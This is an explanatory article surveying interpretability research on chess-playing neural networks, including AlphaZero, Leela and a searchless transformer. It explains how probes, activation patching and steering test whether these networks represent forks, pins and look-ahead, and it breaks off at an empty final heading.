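# Forks, Pins and Look-Ahead Inside Chess-Playing Neural Networks

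## Chess tactics, chess networks and the tools for looking inside them

Chess engines are programs that choose chess moves. Several of the strongest now rely on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its AlphaZero network by having it play against itself. A volunteer project called Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0 for short) then publicly rebuilt the method and improved on it. Interpretability research tries to work out how such a network arrives at its output by examining the intermediate numbers it produces, called activations. Chess suits this work partly because an engine can check the facts of any position.

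Tactics let researchers ask a precise question about how a network chooses its moves. Suppose a network plays a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. It may have matched a familiar shape, registered two separate threats and added them up, or calculated that the enemy king will have to move and that the knight will then capture the other piece. The move is the same in all three cases. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes the two extremes. A network might reason about future moves, as human players do, or it might play forks simply because it recognizes the geometry of the position.

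### A fork, move by move

A fork is one move that attacks two or more enemy pieces at once. A royal fork attacks the king and the queen, so the queen is normally lost. For example, suppose White has a king on g1 and a knight on d5, and Black has a king on g8, a queen on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the knight to e7, written Ne7+ (the plus sign means check), where it attacks both the king and the queen. No Black piece can capture the knight, and nothing can block a knight's check, so the king has to move to f8 or h8. The knight then takes the queen.

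Two other knight moves in the same position each make only one of the fork's two threats. Nb6 attacks the queen, which can move away. Nf6+ gives check without attacking the queen, and the g7 pawn captures the knight. Neither threat wins anything by itself. The fork works because Black must use the turn to answer the check and can't also save the queen.

If Black also has a bishop on b4, the knight on e7 still attacks the king and queen, but the bishop can capture it. A network that had learned only the shape of the fork would still play Ne7+. A network that added up threats would avoid the mistake only if it included a penalty for landing on a guarded square, while one that looked ahead would find the bishop's capture among Black's immediate replies. In practice the three possibilities overlap, because enough shape rules, with enough exceptions, give the right move in almost every position.

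In the example, Ne7+ is a forcing move, one that the opponent must answer at once. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so Ne7+ is the first move, the king's step is the second and the capture on c8 is the third. A sacrifice gives up material for a larger return later. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) counts a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting value anywhere along the principal variation, which a computer can check.

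If a White rook is on e1, a Black knight on e5 and the Black king on e8, with nothing else on the file, the knight is in an absolute pin. It may not move, because the rook would then be giving check. A Black rook on e5 could still move along the file. An absolute pin follows from the rules alone, whereas the value of a fork depends on what happens over the next two moves, so a network could represent absolute pins perfectly without looking ahead.

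Researchers who need thousands of examples have to make these definitions stricter. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) counts a move as a royal fork only if it captures nothing, lands on an adequately defended square and attacks both the king and the queen. It excludes queen forks, which usually lead to an even trade of queens, and king forks, which are rare.

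### How a board becomes a move

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A square-token transformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so it keeps one vector per square.

The input for each square is twelve numbers, one for each kind of piece on each side. The number for the piece on that square is 1, and the rest are 0. The program flips the board so that the player to move always plays from the same edge. The design in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also includes the square's contents in the seven previous positions, which makes 96 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into the square's token, a vector of 768 numbers in the Leela network T82 and 1,024 in the later BT4.

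Attention then moves information between squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give the standard formulas. For a receiving square *i* and a sending square *j*, with vectors x_i and x_j of length *d*:

score e_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

weight α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

output z_i = Σ_j α_ij (x_j W_V)

The three W's are learned matrices. If *i* is e7 and *j* is d5, the network multiplies each square's vector by its matrix and takes the dot product of the two results. This score is large when the results point the same way. The second line turns the scores for all 64 senders into weights that add up to one, and the third uses those weights to mix information from the senders and delivers the result to e7. Each layer runs many of these units, called attention heads, in parallel, with 24 in T82 and 32 in BT4. L5H2 means layer 5, head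 2.

Leela and Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, also add a learned term for board geometry to the attention scores. Monroe and Chalmers plotted the weights in their largest network and found that most heads each follow the movement of one kind of piece. A knight head links d5 with e7 whether or not a knight stands on either square.

The attention head L10H4 in BT4 usually picks out the enemy pieces that can move to a given square, but it seems to match patterns rather than check the rules, so it can be wrong. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by the Lc0 team, maps the head on a board where it gives weight to a knight on d4 as a piece that could reach f6, which is not a knight's move away. The team guesses that the head combines two rough tests: whether the piece's square is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from the target, and whether some piece of the same type can reach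 the target. On this board, another knight and a bishop could both reach f6, and the d4 knight was a bishop's move away, so it passed both tests.

The feed-forward layer, which follows attention, is a small network that processes each square's vector separately. Both kinds of layer read from a running set of vectors, called the residual stream, and add their results to it rather than replacing it. In T82, the token for d5 starts with little more than the fact that a friendly knight stands there, but by the last of the network's 15 layers it may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the board. In BT4, the input stage mixes information about the whole board into every square's vector before the first layer.

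AlphaZero is a convolutional network, which at each step updates its representation of each square using the neighbouring squares. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1. This is a drawback in chess, where a bishop can cross the board in one move.

At the end the network has to name a move. In Monroe and colleagues' design, a learned linear map turns the final vector of every square into a "source" vector q, and another turns it into a "destination" vector k. The raw score, or logit, of the move from square *s* to square *t* is the scaled dot product of the two:

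logit(s → t) = q_s · k_t / √d

That gives a 64-by-64 grid with an entry for every pair of squares. Castling counts as a two-square king move. Pawn promotions get 256 extra entries, one for each choice of piece on each route to the last rank, which brings the total to 4,352. T82 puts the final vectors through small two-layer networks before multiplying them, but the principle is the same. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the policy. The network also uses all 64 squares to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. This second output is called the value.

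Under the policy formula, the logit of Ne7+ depends directly on only two vectors, those of d5 and e7. If the network computes anything useful about the queen on c8, some attention head must carry the result to d5 or e7 before the last layer ends for it to affect that logit. Much of the research exploits this constraint. It led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network would also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

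### The network and the search around it

In tournaments, engines usually combine these networks with search. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and runs the network on each position it reaches. The search uses the network's policy to choose which moves to explore and its value to evaluate the resulting positions. It visits moves more often if they have a high policy probability or have led to good results, and the engine plays the most-visited move.

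In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much search adds to playing strength. They used Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. AlphaZero's policy rated 1777 in their tournament on its own and 2470 with 400 search simulations per move. Leela's T82 rated 2292 and 2858 under the same two conditions.

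Studies of look-ahead in chess networks examine a single pass from input to output, with the tree search switched off. A network looks ahead if it represents likely future moves and uses those representations to choose its current move. It could do this without searching, which would also require it to compare several lines of play and choose between them by their outcomes.

Leela's training gives some reason to expect either internal calculation or a very large stock of patterns. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, its policy learns to reproduce the share of visits that the tree search gave each move. Both would help the policy produce in one pass what the search found in hundreds of passes.

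Playing strength alone does not show whether a network calculates ahead or recognizes patterns. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4 on checkmate puzzles, allowing a single pass per position. It solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 89.0% of the mates in three and 70.7% of the mates in five. Imperfect calculation would produce that decline, but so would reliance on patterns that grow rarer as the mates get longer. Performance does rule out simple memorization of whole positions, because Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% of their test puzzles even though only 1.33% of the starting boards had appeared in its training data.

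The networks in the table differ most in what their designers trained them to do.

| Network | Training goal | Size | Input | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Match the choices of its own tree search and predict results, in games against itself | 27.6 million parameters; convolutional | Board with recent positions | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | Match tree-search results produced with an earlier Leela network; predict results | 109 million; 15 layers | 64 squares, eight most recent boards (retrained for the look-ahead study to need only the current one) | Jenner and colleagues |
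| Leela BT4 | As T82 | 191 million; 15 layers | 64 squares, eight most recent boards, castling and draw-rule information | Lc0 |
| Maia-3 | Predict the move a human of a given rating played, and the result | 5, 23 or 79 million; 8 layers | 64 squares, eight most recent boards, both players' ratings | Monroe and colleagues |
| Searchless transformer | Predict the win probability that the engine Stockfish assigns to a move, in 128 bands | 270 million; 16 layers | 77 characters of text describing the board, plus one move | Ruoss and colleagues |

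Ruoss and colleagues, writing before the Leela project had published T82's design, describe the network as convolutional. Jenner and colleagues, who worked on its internals, show that it is a transformer. The 270-million-parameter network has no from-to policy. It takes the current board and one candidate move and returns a score, so a small external program has to run it once for every legal move and pick the move with the best score. The term "searchless" still fits because the network never receives the board that the move would produce.

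Unlike the other networks, Maia-3 is built to predict human moves, including mistakes. If a player rated 1100 would miss Ne7+, Maia-3 should predict a different move at that rating.

### Reading activations and changing them

The tools for studying these networks either read activations, which are the numbers inside the network, or change them. Reading can show that certain activations correlate with a fact about the board. Researchers can test whether those activations cause the network to choose a move by changing them and seeing whether the move changes.

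A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as "White can fork king and queen", from a network's activations. If it succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Probes also need a baseline, because a classifier can compute part of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues compare theirs with probes on the raw input, while Jenner and colleagues use probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

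The logit lens feeds an intermediate layer's activations to the final policy output, as if the network ended there. Applied to the fork, it might show that Ne7+ already ranks highest after layer 9, as far as the policy output can decode that layer's activations. As Litman notes, the lens misses information stored in a form that the policy output does not pick up.

Ablation removes a component's output to measure how the result changes. Litman subtracts one attention head's contribution from the residual stream and records the change in a single move's logit. A large fall means that the head was supporting the move in that position, but it does not show what the head was contributing. A small fall is weak evidence that the head is irrelevant to the move, because other heads may perform the same function.

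Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two boards that differ in one detail, then copies activations at a chosen place from one run into the other. In the example, the second board could have the Black queen on b8 instead of c8, where Ne7+ is a harmless check. If copying the e7 vector at layer 10 from the second run into the first makes Ne7+ much less likely, then that vector held information about the difference between the boards, and the network's choice of move depended on it. The choice of the second board determines which difference the experiment can detect.

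Jenner and colleagues report such effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a move with probability p. A move with a 50% probability has log-odds of 0. If patching lowers the log-odds by 1.88, the odds fall to e^−1.88, about 0.15 to 1, and the probability falls to 13%. The same drop in log-odds takes a move from 90% to 58%, which is a slightly smaller change in percentage points. Log-odds depend on the rival moves because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. Litman prefers a single logit because it does not depend on the rival moves.

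Forks make it hard to test for look-ahead by patching. The third move of the principal variation captures the queen on c8, so a network that looks ahead should depend on information stored at that square. But a network that only adds up present threats would also depend on c8, because the queen is already there. A patching effect on c8 would therefore not establish whether the network represents the coming capture. Distinguishing the two explanations requires positions where the future square is unremarkable on the present board, or a method that isolates what the network stores there.

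Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, with a multiplier that sets the strength:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

If pushing along a direction labelled "king safety" makes the network sacrifice less often, the direction can influence the network's choices, but this doesn't show that the network relies on it in ordinary play. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so Sandmann and colleagues compare their steering results with those of 50 random directions.

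All these methods leave the researcher to decide where to look, and single neurons are poor candidates, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse features are an attempt to untangle them. A transcoder is a stand-in for a feed-forward layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input while using only a few of its many units at a time. In Lin and colleagues' version for BT4, each layer has 16,384 features, and only the 30 strongest may be active on any one square:

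z = the K largest entries of (W_E x + b_E), with all others set to zero

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the square's vector going into the layer, z holds the feature strengths and ŷ approximates the layer's true output. Researchers name a feature by studying the boards and squares where it is strongest. In the sample they tested, one feature in BT4's first layer is active only on enemy knights.

A feature's name is a correlational claim, like a probe's result, and it describes a stand-in that copies the original layer imperfectly. Lin and colleagues get causal evidence by steering. They set α to −1 in the steering formula and use the feature's own contribution as the direction, which removes that feature from the residual stream. They then measure how much the probability of each move changes.

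## AlphaZero: human concepts and plans read from its activations

The search for human concepts inside chess networks starts with AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to read familiar chess ideas from its activations, in a 2021 preprint and a 2022 journal article. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learn from data that people produced, and people choose a classifier's categories. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so if its activations contain something like "the queen is under attack", it can't have copied the idea from human players. It most likely learned the idea because the idea helps in playing chess.

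The probes' training positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, and chess players and programmers had already named the concepts being probed. The method can therefore find human concepts in AlphaZero, but it can't show how much of the network they account for.

### One probe for every layer and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an engine that evaluated positions using a hand-written formula with separate terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, many of them yes-or-no facts such as "this side has a pair of bishops". Sandmann and colleagues later used Stockfish's terms to describe which moves Leela's successive layers prefer.

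AlphaZero's main body has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations, or 256 per square. For each concept, the researchers fitted a new probe at every layer, and repeated this for networks saved at different points in a training run of a million steps. With z as the layer's activations, the probes are:

numerical concepts: prediction = w · z + b

yes-or-no concepts: prediction = σ(w · z + b)

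The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights w pushes most of them to zero, so each probe relies on a small share of the activations. For numerical concepts, the score is r², the share of the variation that the probe explains on new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For example, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

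McGrath and colleagues put the scores for each concept on a "what-when-where" plot, with training time on one axis and depth in the network on the other. Two edges of the plot serve as baselines. Layer 0 is the raw input, and training step 0 is a network with random weights, where a good score would mean only that spreading the input over thousands of activations makes the concept easier to fit. Any improvement over both baselines comes from training. Since the input already contains all the information about the board, the network only rearranges that information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

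Stockfish's total score shows the typical pattern. Probes could barely predict it before 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar plots. The timing fits changes in AlphaZero's play. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues report that the network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, attributed the result to the earlier network's crude evaluation of material.

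Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. To check, the researchers had successive versions play each other in 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The 64,000-step network was rated 365 Elo above the 32,000-step one in the sharp openings and 343 above it in the quiet ones. For the next doubling of training, the leads were 152 and 123. Both differences between sharp and quiet openings fit Kramnik's view, but they are small.

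### Forks, pins and threats on the concept list

The list includes forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks, and absolute pins of every piece that can be pinned. The table gives the concepts closest to tactics, with the total score for comparison.

| Concept | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's evaluation of the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Threats | Stockfish 8's score for undefended pieces, safe pawn attacks and similar | Relatively low; peaks in an early layer, then falls |
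| Queen capture | One side can capture the other's queen | High; rises over the early layers |
| Mate threat | The opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn | High; rises throughout the network |
| Forks | An unpinned pawn, knight, bishop or rook attacks two pieces worth more than itself | Plots only |
| Absolute pins | A side has a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen pinned to its king | Plots only |
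| Captures on a given square | A capture is possible on one of eight squares, or came next in the human game | Plots only |

McGrath and colleagues plot the fork and pin results but don't state or discuss the accuracies. Even perfect scores for forks would reveal little about planning, because the definition covers only forks that are already on the board. In the example where a knight moves from d5 to e7, the concept is false until the knight lands, and then true even if a Black bishop on b4 can capture it. A probe for this concept tests whether the network represents the shape of a fork, not whether it anticipates a fork or can tell that one fails.

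AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, which would lower the score for the general threats term. The information may also be spread over too many activations for a sparse probe to collect, and the good scores for specific threats, such as capturing the queen, suggest that this explains at least part of the low score. Scores fall in later layers, so probing only the last layer would miss the information. The network either discards it after using it or re-encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

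Of the concepts on the list, the mate threat is the closest to look-ahead, because it depends on a move the opponent has not yet played. McGrath and colleagues take its presence in the activations as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. This shows that the activations contain information about the consequences of a possible move, but not that AlphaZero uses that information to choose its own moves.

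The researchers found another hint in the probe's mistakes. In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it scored White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that many of these positions fall in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for the coming capture, because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture. This explanation is reasonable, but a probe that had simply learned to treat an attack on the queen as good for White would make the same errors.

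McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using any labels. One pattern in the third layer appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained. The plots of concept scores also leave these layers largely unexplained, since scores for most concepts stop rising after about ten layers and the list of concepts contains little that the second half of the network might be computing.

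### Plans that the search preferred

To find ideas that nobody had put on a list, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, turned to the tree search. From a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. They ran the network on every position along these lines and looked for a direction v in its activations that separates the chosen line from a rejected one:

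minimize Σ|v_i|, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every depth t

Here z⁺_t holds the activations for the position t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻_t those for the same depth in the rejected line. Minimizing the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers added further constraints from rejected lines that branch off later. (As written, v = 0 satisfies every constraint, so a working version also needs a margin or a fixed scale.)

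In the fork position, the chosen line would be Ne7+, Kh8 and Nxc8, and a rejected line might begin with Nb6 and a queen move. A vector that separates the two could represent the double attack, the check, the extra material or anything else that differs between them. Such a vector is easy to find with 16,384 activations and comparatively few constraints, so the method depends heavily on the filters that follow.

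Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. They then tested whether each concept, represented as a vector, could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected other positions that satisfied the vector's constraints and chose a student that agreed with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the final network's policy on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they plot, these students improved much more than students trained on random AlphaZero positions. The test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

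The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter tests only a statistical property of the activations, so a strong player might still recognize an idea that passes it, and Schut and colleagues accept that any judgement of novelty is partly subjective.

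Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

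One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas could be. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3 at once, while AlphaZero first played it to g5 to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

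Schut and colleagues report that all four participants improved. One went from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, another from 4 to 7 out of 12, a third from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

The sample is tiny, and the grandmasters were not tested on concepts they had not studied, so they may have learned to try the stranger-looking move rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

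The grandmasters and the student networks learned from moves and never received the vector. Their progress therefore shows that the positions a vector picks out have something learnable in common, but not that AlphaZero uses the vector. The method also starts from lines that the search has already produced and runs the network separately on each position, so it doesn't show whether a single pass on the position where the search began contains the plan.

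### The same contrast in Leela

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) uses the contrast between better and worse lines to study an older, convolutional Leela network. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it learns to rebuild activations from a few active features instead of imitating a layer's output. Poupart's autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and it recovers 81% of the variation in the activations.

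Each training example joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position, from either a better or a worse line. Poupart divided the features into a common set c and a differentiating set d, and added a penalty to the training objective:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term grows when the common features differ between the two lines. The second term multiplies the differentiating features entry by entry, so it grows when the same feature is active in both lines. Ideally, c would describe the shared starting position and d would hold whatever makes one line better. Poupart sampled the lines using a score based on the network's raw outputs, not a full tree search, so "better" means better by that score.

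The sanity checks were discouraging. Poupart trained a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a better or a worse line, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. The probe scored 0.566 on the differentiating features and 0.537 on the common features, while guessing on balanced data would score about 0.5. (Poupart's text reverses this comparison, but the table is clear.) The differentiating features therefore carry little information about which line is better, and only slightly more than the common features, which should carry none.

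Some features were clearly artefacts. One responded mostly to the square a1, regardless of what was on it, and another was active across almost the whole board in one line of play but inactive in an unrelated position. Others look more promising, including one that seems to mark squares where a rook can capture or give check. Poupart describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show that such features can occur but not that they are common.

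### From readable to used

A probe may pick up information that the network never uses. It may also read something that merely accompanies the concept, and testing it on new positions won't expose this mistake if the two occur together there as well. McGrath and colleagues discuss this problem. The natural remedy is to change the concept and watch the output, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, moving an absolutely pinned queen out of the attacker's reach removes the pin but also puts its own king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this but may put the network in a state that never arises in play. A later experiment on absolute pins in the searchless transformer measures the gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses.

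The closest McGrath and colleagues come to testing use is a model that predicts AlphaZero's value output from a list of concept scores c:

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

The weights, fitted at successive points in training, show which concepts go with a high value. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues find that material and space matter first, from about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gain most of their weight from 32,000 steps on, and by 128,000 the relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess manuals. But the concept scores in this model come from the board, not from the network's activations. The fit would look much the same if AlphaZero relied on something correlated with king safety, so it is evidence only of correlation.

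Poupart did not intervene on the network at all. Of the three projects, only that of Schut and colleagues includes a direct test, which appears in the preprint. Schut and colleagues first found vectors for known strategic themes, using a test suite with 100 positions per theme and a set of accepted solutions for each position. They then pushed the activations towards a theme's vector:

new z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

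The network's policy chose more of the accepted moves after its activations were pushed along a theme's vector, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had best separated their theme's positions from others. This is evidence that changing these activations can cause the move to change in the expected direction.

However, the formula makes the result harder to interpret. The best setting for β was 0.01, so the added vector is never longer than 1% of the original activations, while the factor (1 − α) can shrink those activations by much more. Shrinking alone could change the chosen move. Better vectors produced larger gains, which is evidence against that explanation, but the comparison was with the unmodified network. Adding vectors in random directions would have been a stronger control. Schut and colleagues ran this test only on the known themes, so they did not test whether AlphaZero's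 choice of move depends on any of the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

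## Absolute pins in a searchless transformer: how probes and patches can mislead

Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activations towards human themes but did not compare the effect with pushes in other directions. A later experiment on absolute pins included that comparison, which weakened evidence that at first looked convincing. The experiment used Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter searchless transformer, which scores one candidate move at a time.

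### How the network scores a move

Ruoss and colleagues built the training data from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16 fifty milliseconds for every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have kept a single copy of the engine busy for about 8,864 days. Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn, written c here, and a standard formula turns this into a win percentage:

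win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c))

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) comes to 59%. Each of the network's 128 bands of win percentage, or buckets, is about 0.8 points wide. The output is a probability for every bucket, and a small program averages over them:

Q(a) = Σ_i v_i · P(bucket i | board, move a)

Here v_i is the win percentage that bucket i stands for. The program plays the move with the highest Q.

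The network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level and was striking in 2024 for a network without search. Against other programs, it earned only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably than people do.

Chessformers, the square-token networks behind Leela and Maia-3, have since overtaken this searchless transformer. Monroe and Chalmers matched its strength with a thirtieth of the computation. In a later tournament by Monroe and colleagues, a 191-million-parameter Chessformer playing straight from its policy rated 2374, against 2299 for the older network. It used about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with the older network's 427 billion, largely because it runs once per position and not once per legal move. It solved slightly fewer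 puzzles, 93.5% against 94.2%. That Chessformer is probably BT4, since *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) finds that a BT4 checkpoint matches it in every published dimension and in puzzle score.

The text input makes pins awkward to represent because it lists the squares row by row. In the earlier example, with a White rook on e1, a Black knight on e5 and the Black king on e8, the knight's character comes 24 places after the king's, and the rook's comes 32 places after the knight's. The network starts with no information that the three squares lie on a line, so it has to learn files and diagonals from the data. Ruoss and colleagues state that they used learned position encodings, which do not impose weaker attention between distant characters. Monroe and colleagues argue that the design does weaken this attention, making the problem worse, but they attribute the effect to rotary embeddings,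 another way of encoding position.

### Reading the pin

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that a linear probe can identify absolute pins from the network's activations. The probe scored well above three baselines, each of which checks for a different way the result could be misleading.

A bitboard is a list of zeros and ones recording which piece stands on which square. A linear probe on the bitboard can add points for a rook on e1, a knight on e5 and a king on e8. It can also subtract points for a pawn on e7, which would break the pin, but it would then subtract them in every position, even when there is no rook on the file. Such a probe may still beat guessing, because pins are more common when many rooks, bishops and queens remain on the board. The baseline measures how well a probe can do using only these crude regularities.

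The second baseline is an untrained copy of the network. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda warns, about a network trained on the board game Othello, that a probe may compute a feature itself instead of reading it out. An untrained network scrambles the board into thousands of new combinations, and some of these could happen to help the probe compute pins. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the pins easier to read.

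For the third baseline, the researchers trained probes on random labels. A flexible enough probe can fit even noise, and a good score on random labels would reveal this. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applies a similar test to a small language model, shuffling the labels 999 times. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the scores on shuffled labels averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61.

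These baselines make it hard to dismiss the pin probe's results as an artefact, but they don't show exactly what the probe detects. A probe that had only learned to detect an enemy rook, bishop or queen lined up with the king would still identify many real pins and could beat all three baselines.

### Pushing along the pin direction

The researchers next used mean-difference patching to test for causation. In its usual form, the method averages the activations over positions with a pin, averages them over positions without one, and subtracts:

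d = mean(z with a pin) − mean(z without a pin)

Adding d should make the activations for an ordinary position more like those for a position with a pin, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Although its name includes "patching", the method is closer to steering than to copying activations from one board, because it uses only the average difference.

The push changed the network's value predictions, often by enough to move them into another bucket. Many interpretability arguments stop here, with evidence that a probe can read the concept and that changing the corresponding activations changes the output. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of another chess-playing model, sets a stricter standard for causal evidence. The experimenter must change only the internal quantity, and the output must change in the way the claim predicts. The pin study's two further controls bear on these requirements.

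### A placebo with a larger effect

The usual control for a push is a random direction. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of image-processing transformers, compares removing a probe's direction with removing ten random ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 200 matched controls in a transformer trained on matching brackets. Removing the probe's direction caused a drop of about 64%, compared with an average of 0.0001% for the controls, but it did not erase the information that the probe had been trained to read.

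Random directions are a weak control. The searchless transformer keeps 1,024 numbers for each token, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√1024, or 0.03. Pushing the activations in a random direction therefore barely affects any particular direction that later layers read. Almost any direction tied to something the network uses will have a larger effect, even if the researcher has mislabelled it. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* counts random-direction controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate a causal effect on behaviour.

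Its placebo is a direction for the geometric alignment of a king with a slider (a rook, bishop or queen). Every absolute pin requires this alignment, but many such alignments involve no pin. For example, if a Black pawn also stands on e7, the White rook and Black king are still aligned, but the knight is free to move because the pawn shields the king. When the researchers pushed equally far along each direction, the placebo changed the output more than the pin direction did.

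One might suspect that the placebo worked by containing a good deal of the pin direction, but the two were nearly perpendicular. For a small push of size α along a direction d of length 1, the change in the output is roughly

change ≈ α (g · d)

where g is the direction to which the output is most sensitive. Two perpendicular directions can both have a component along g, and the one closer to g will have the larger effect. The size of the effect therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a direction. It can't confirm that "pin" is the right name for it.

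The two directions could be nearly perpendicular even though every pin involves an alignment. This could happen if the comparison positions without pins contained about as many alignments as the positions with pins, because the subtraction would then cancel what the two groups share.

"Placebo" is a slightly misleading name, because a drug trial's placebo is inert and a king-slider alignment isn't. A rook facing a king may be one exchange away from a pin or a check, so it should affect a good evaluation. The alignment direction's larger effect may mean that the network uses alignments more than pins, while still using pins to some extent. Pushes of equal length also aren't necessarily comparable. If activations normally vary a lot along one direction and very little along the other, the same push is ordinary in the first case and extreme in the second. The control shows that a direction's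 effect on the output isn't enough to conclude that the network uses pins, but it doesn't show that the network ignores them.

### A changed evaluation and an unchanged move

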